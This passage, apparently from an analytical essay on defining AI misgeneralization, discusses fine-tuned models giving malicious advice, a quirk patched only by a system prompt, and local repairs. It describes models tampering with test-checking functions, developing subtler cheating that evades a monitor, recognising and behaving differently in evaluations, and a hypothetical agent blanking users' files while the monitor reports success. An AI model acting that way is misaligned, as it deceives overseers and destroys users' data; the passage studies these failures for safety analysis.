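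It also matters which part of the model's history counts as training. Ordinary conversations were new compared with the fine-tuning data, but the model had surely seen many of them in its earlier training. If that earlier training counts, the conditions were familiar and the model was what had changed. A definition that requires a change of conditions would then exclude the malicious advice for a reason unrelated to the insecure code. To avoid this, its defenders could compare deployment with the stage of training that caused the failure. If they test earlier versions of the model and trace the failure to the fine-tuning, they would compare the fine-tuning examples with the conversations in which the model later failed.

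The experiment can't show how often this happens in released systems. Its training examples were all deliberately bad in the same way. A developer's accidental mistakes are mixed with much good feedback, which might keep a fault from spreading or reverse the spread later. The goblins are more representative in that they appeared by accident in a released product, but they were mostly harmless, and some of the spread may have come from reused answers. Together, the two cases make it plausible that a fault developers have seen and tolerated in one setting will appear in a different form elsewhere, but they don't establish that any serious misconduct in a released model began this way.

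### Repairs that hold in only some settings

Developers usually try to repair the faults they find, and an incomplete repair creates a further problem for the exclusion view. When OpenAI noticed the effects of the GPT-4o update, it first changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). This took effect within hours and reduced much of the harm. OpenAI then fully repaired the fault by restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

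OpenAI couldn't deal with GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins in the same way, because it had begun training the model before it found the cause. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the system prompt for Codex included an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction doesn't change the model's parameters, so anyone who uses the model without it should expect the habit to return.

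Repairs through training can be just as local. ICLR Blogposts describes models that answered questions safely in one format but failed when the same questions came in another, such as multiple choice instead of open-ended. It also describes a study by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the functions that checked their work. When the researchers penalised cheating that a monitor had detected, the models could develop subtler forms that the monitor missed. A coding agent might similarly learn to overwrite files with blank ones instead of using the delete command, so that users would still lose their files while the monitor recorded complete success.

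The difference between tests and real use could matter in the same way. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as coming from an evaluation or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. A model that can make this distinction when asked may not make it otherwise, but in one group of tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model that distinguishes tests from real use might behave well only in tests, so a repair that developers have checked only with recognisable tests may look more complete than it is.

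An incomplete repair can affect how the coding agent's fault is classified. Suppose the agent originally deletes files in 1 task out of 20, in every kind of repository. The developers notice this and retrain it on their usual repositories until the rate there is 1 in 100,000. The rate stays at 1 in 20 in huge repositories that use five languages, which they never tried. If 1 million of the agent's 100 million tasks after release are in such repositories, it will delete files in about 50,000 of those tasks and about 990 of the others.

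Before the repair, the kind of repository made no difference, so deletions after release would have continued what the developers had already seen. After the repair, the agent behaves well on its training tasks and badly in an unfamiliar setting, which fits the ordinary definition of misgeneralization almost perfectly. Yet the developers had seen the fault in training, in 1 task out of 20. Plaut's clause can count it as misgeneralization only if a fault is considered fixed once it has disappeared from the training tasks. On that reading, the repair turned an old failure in the huge repositories into misgeneralization, even though the agent's behaviour there never changed.
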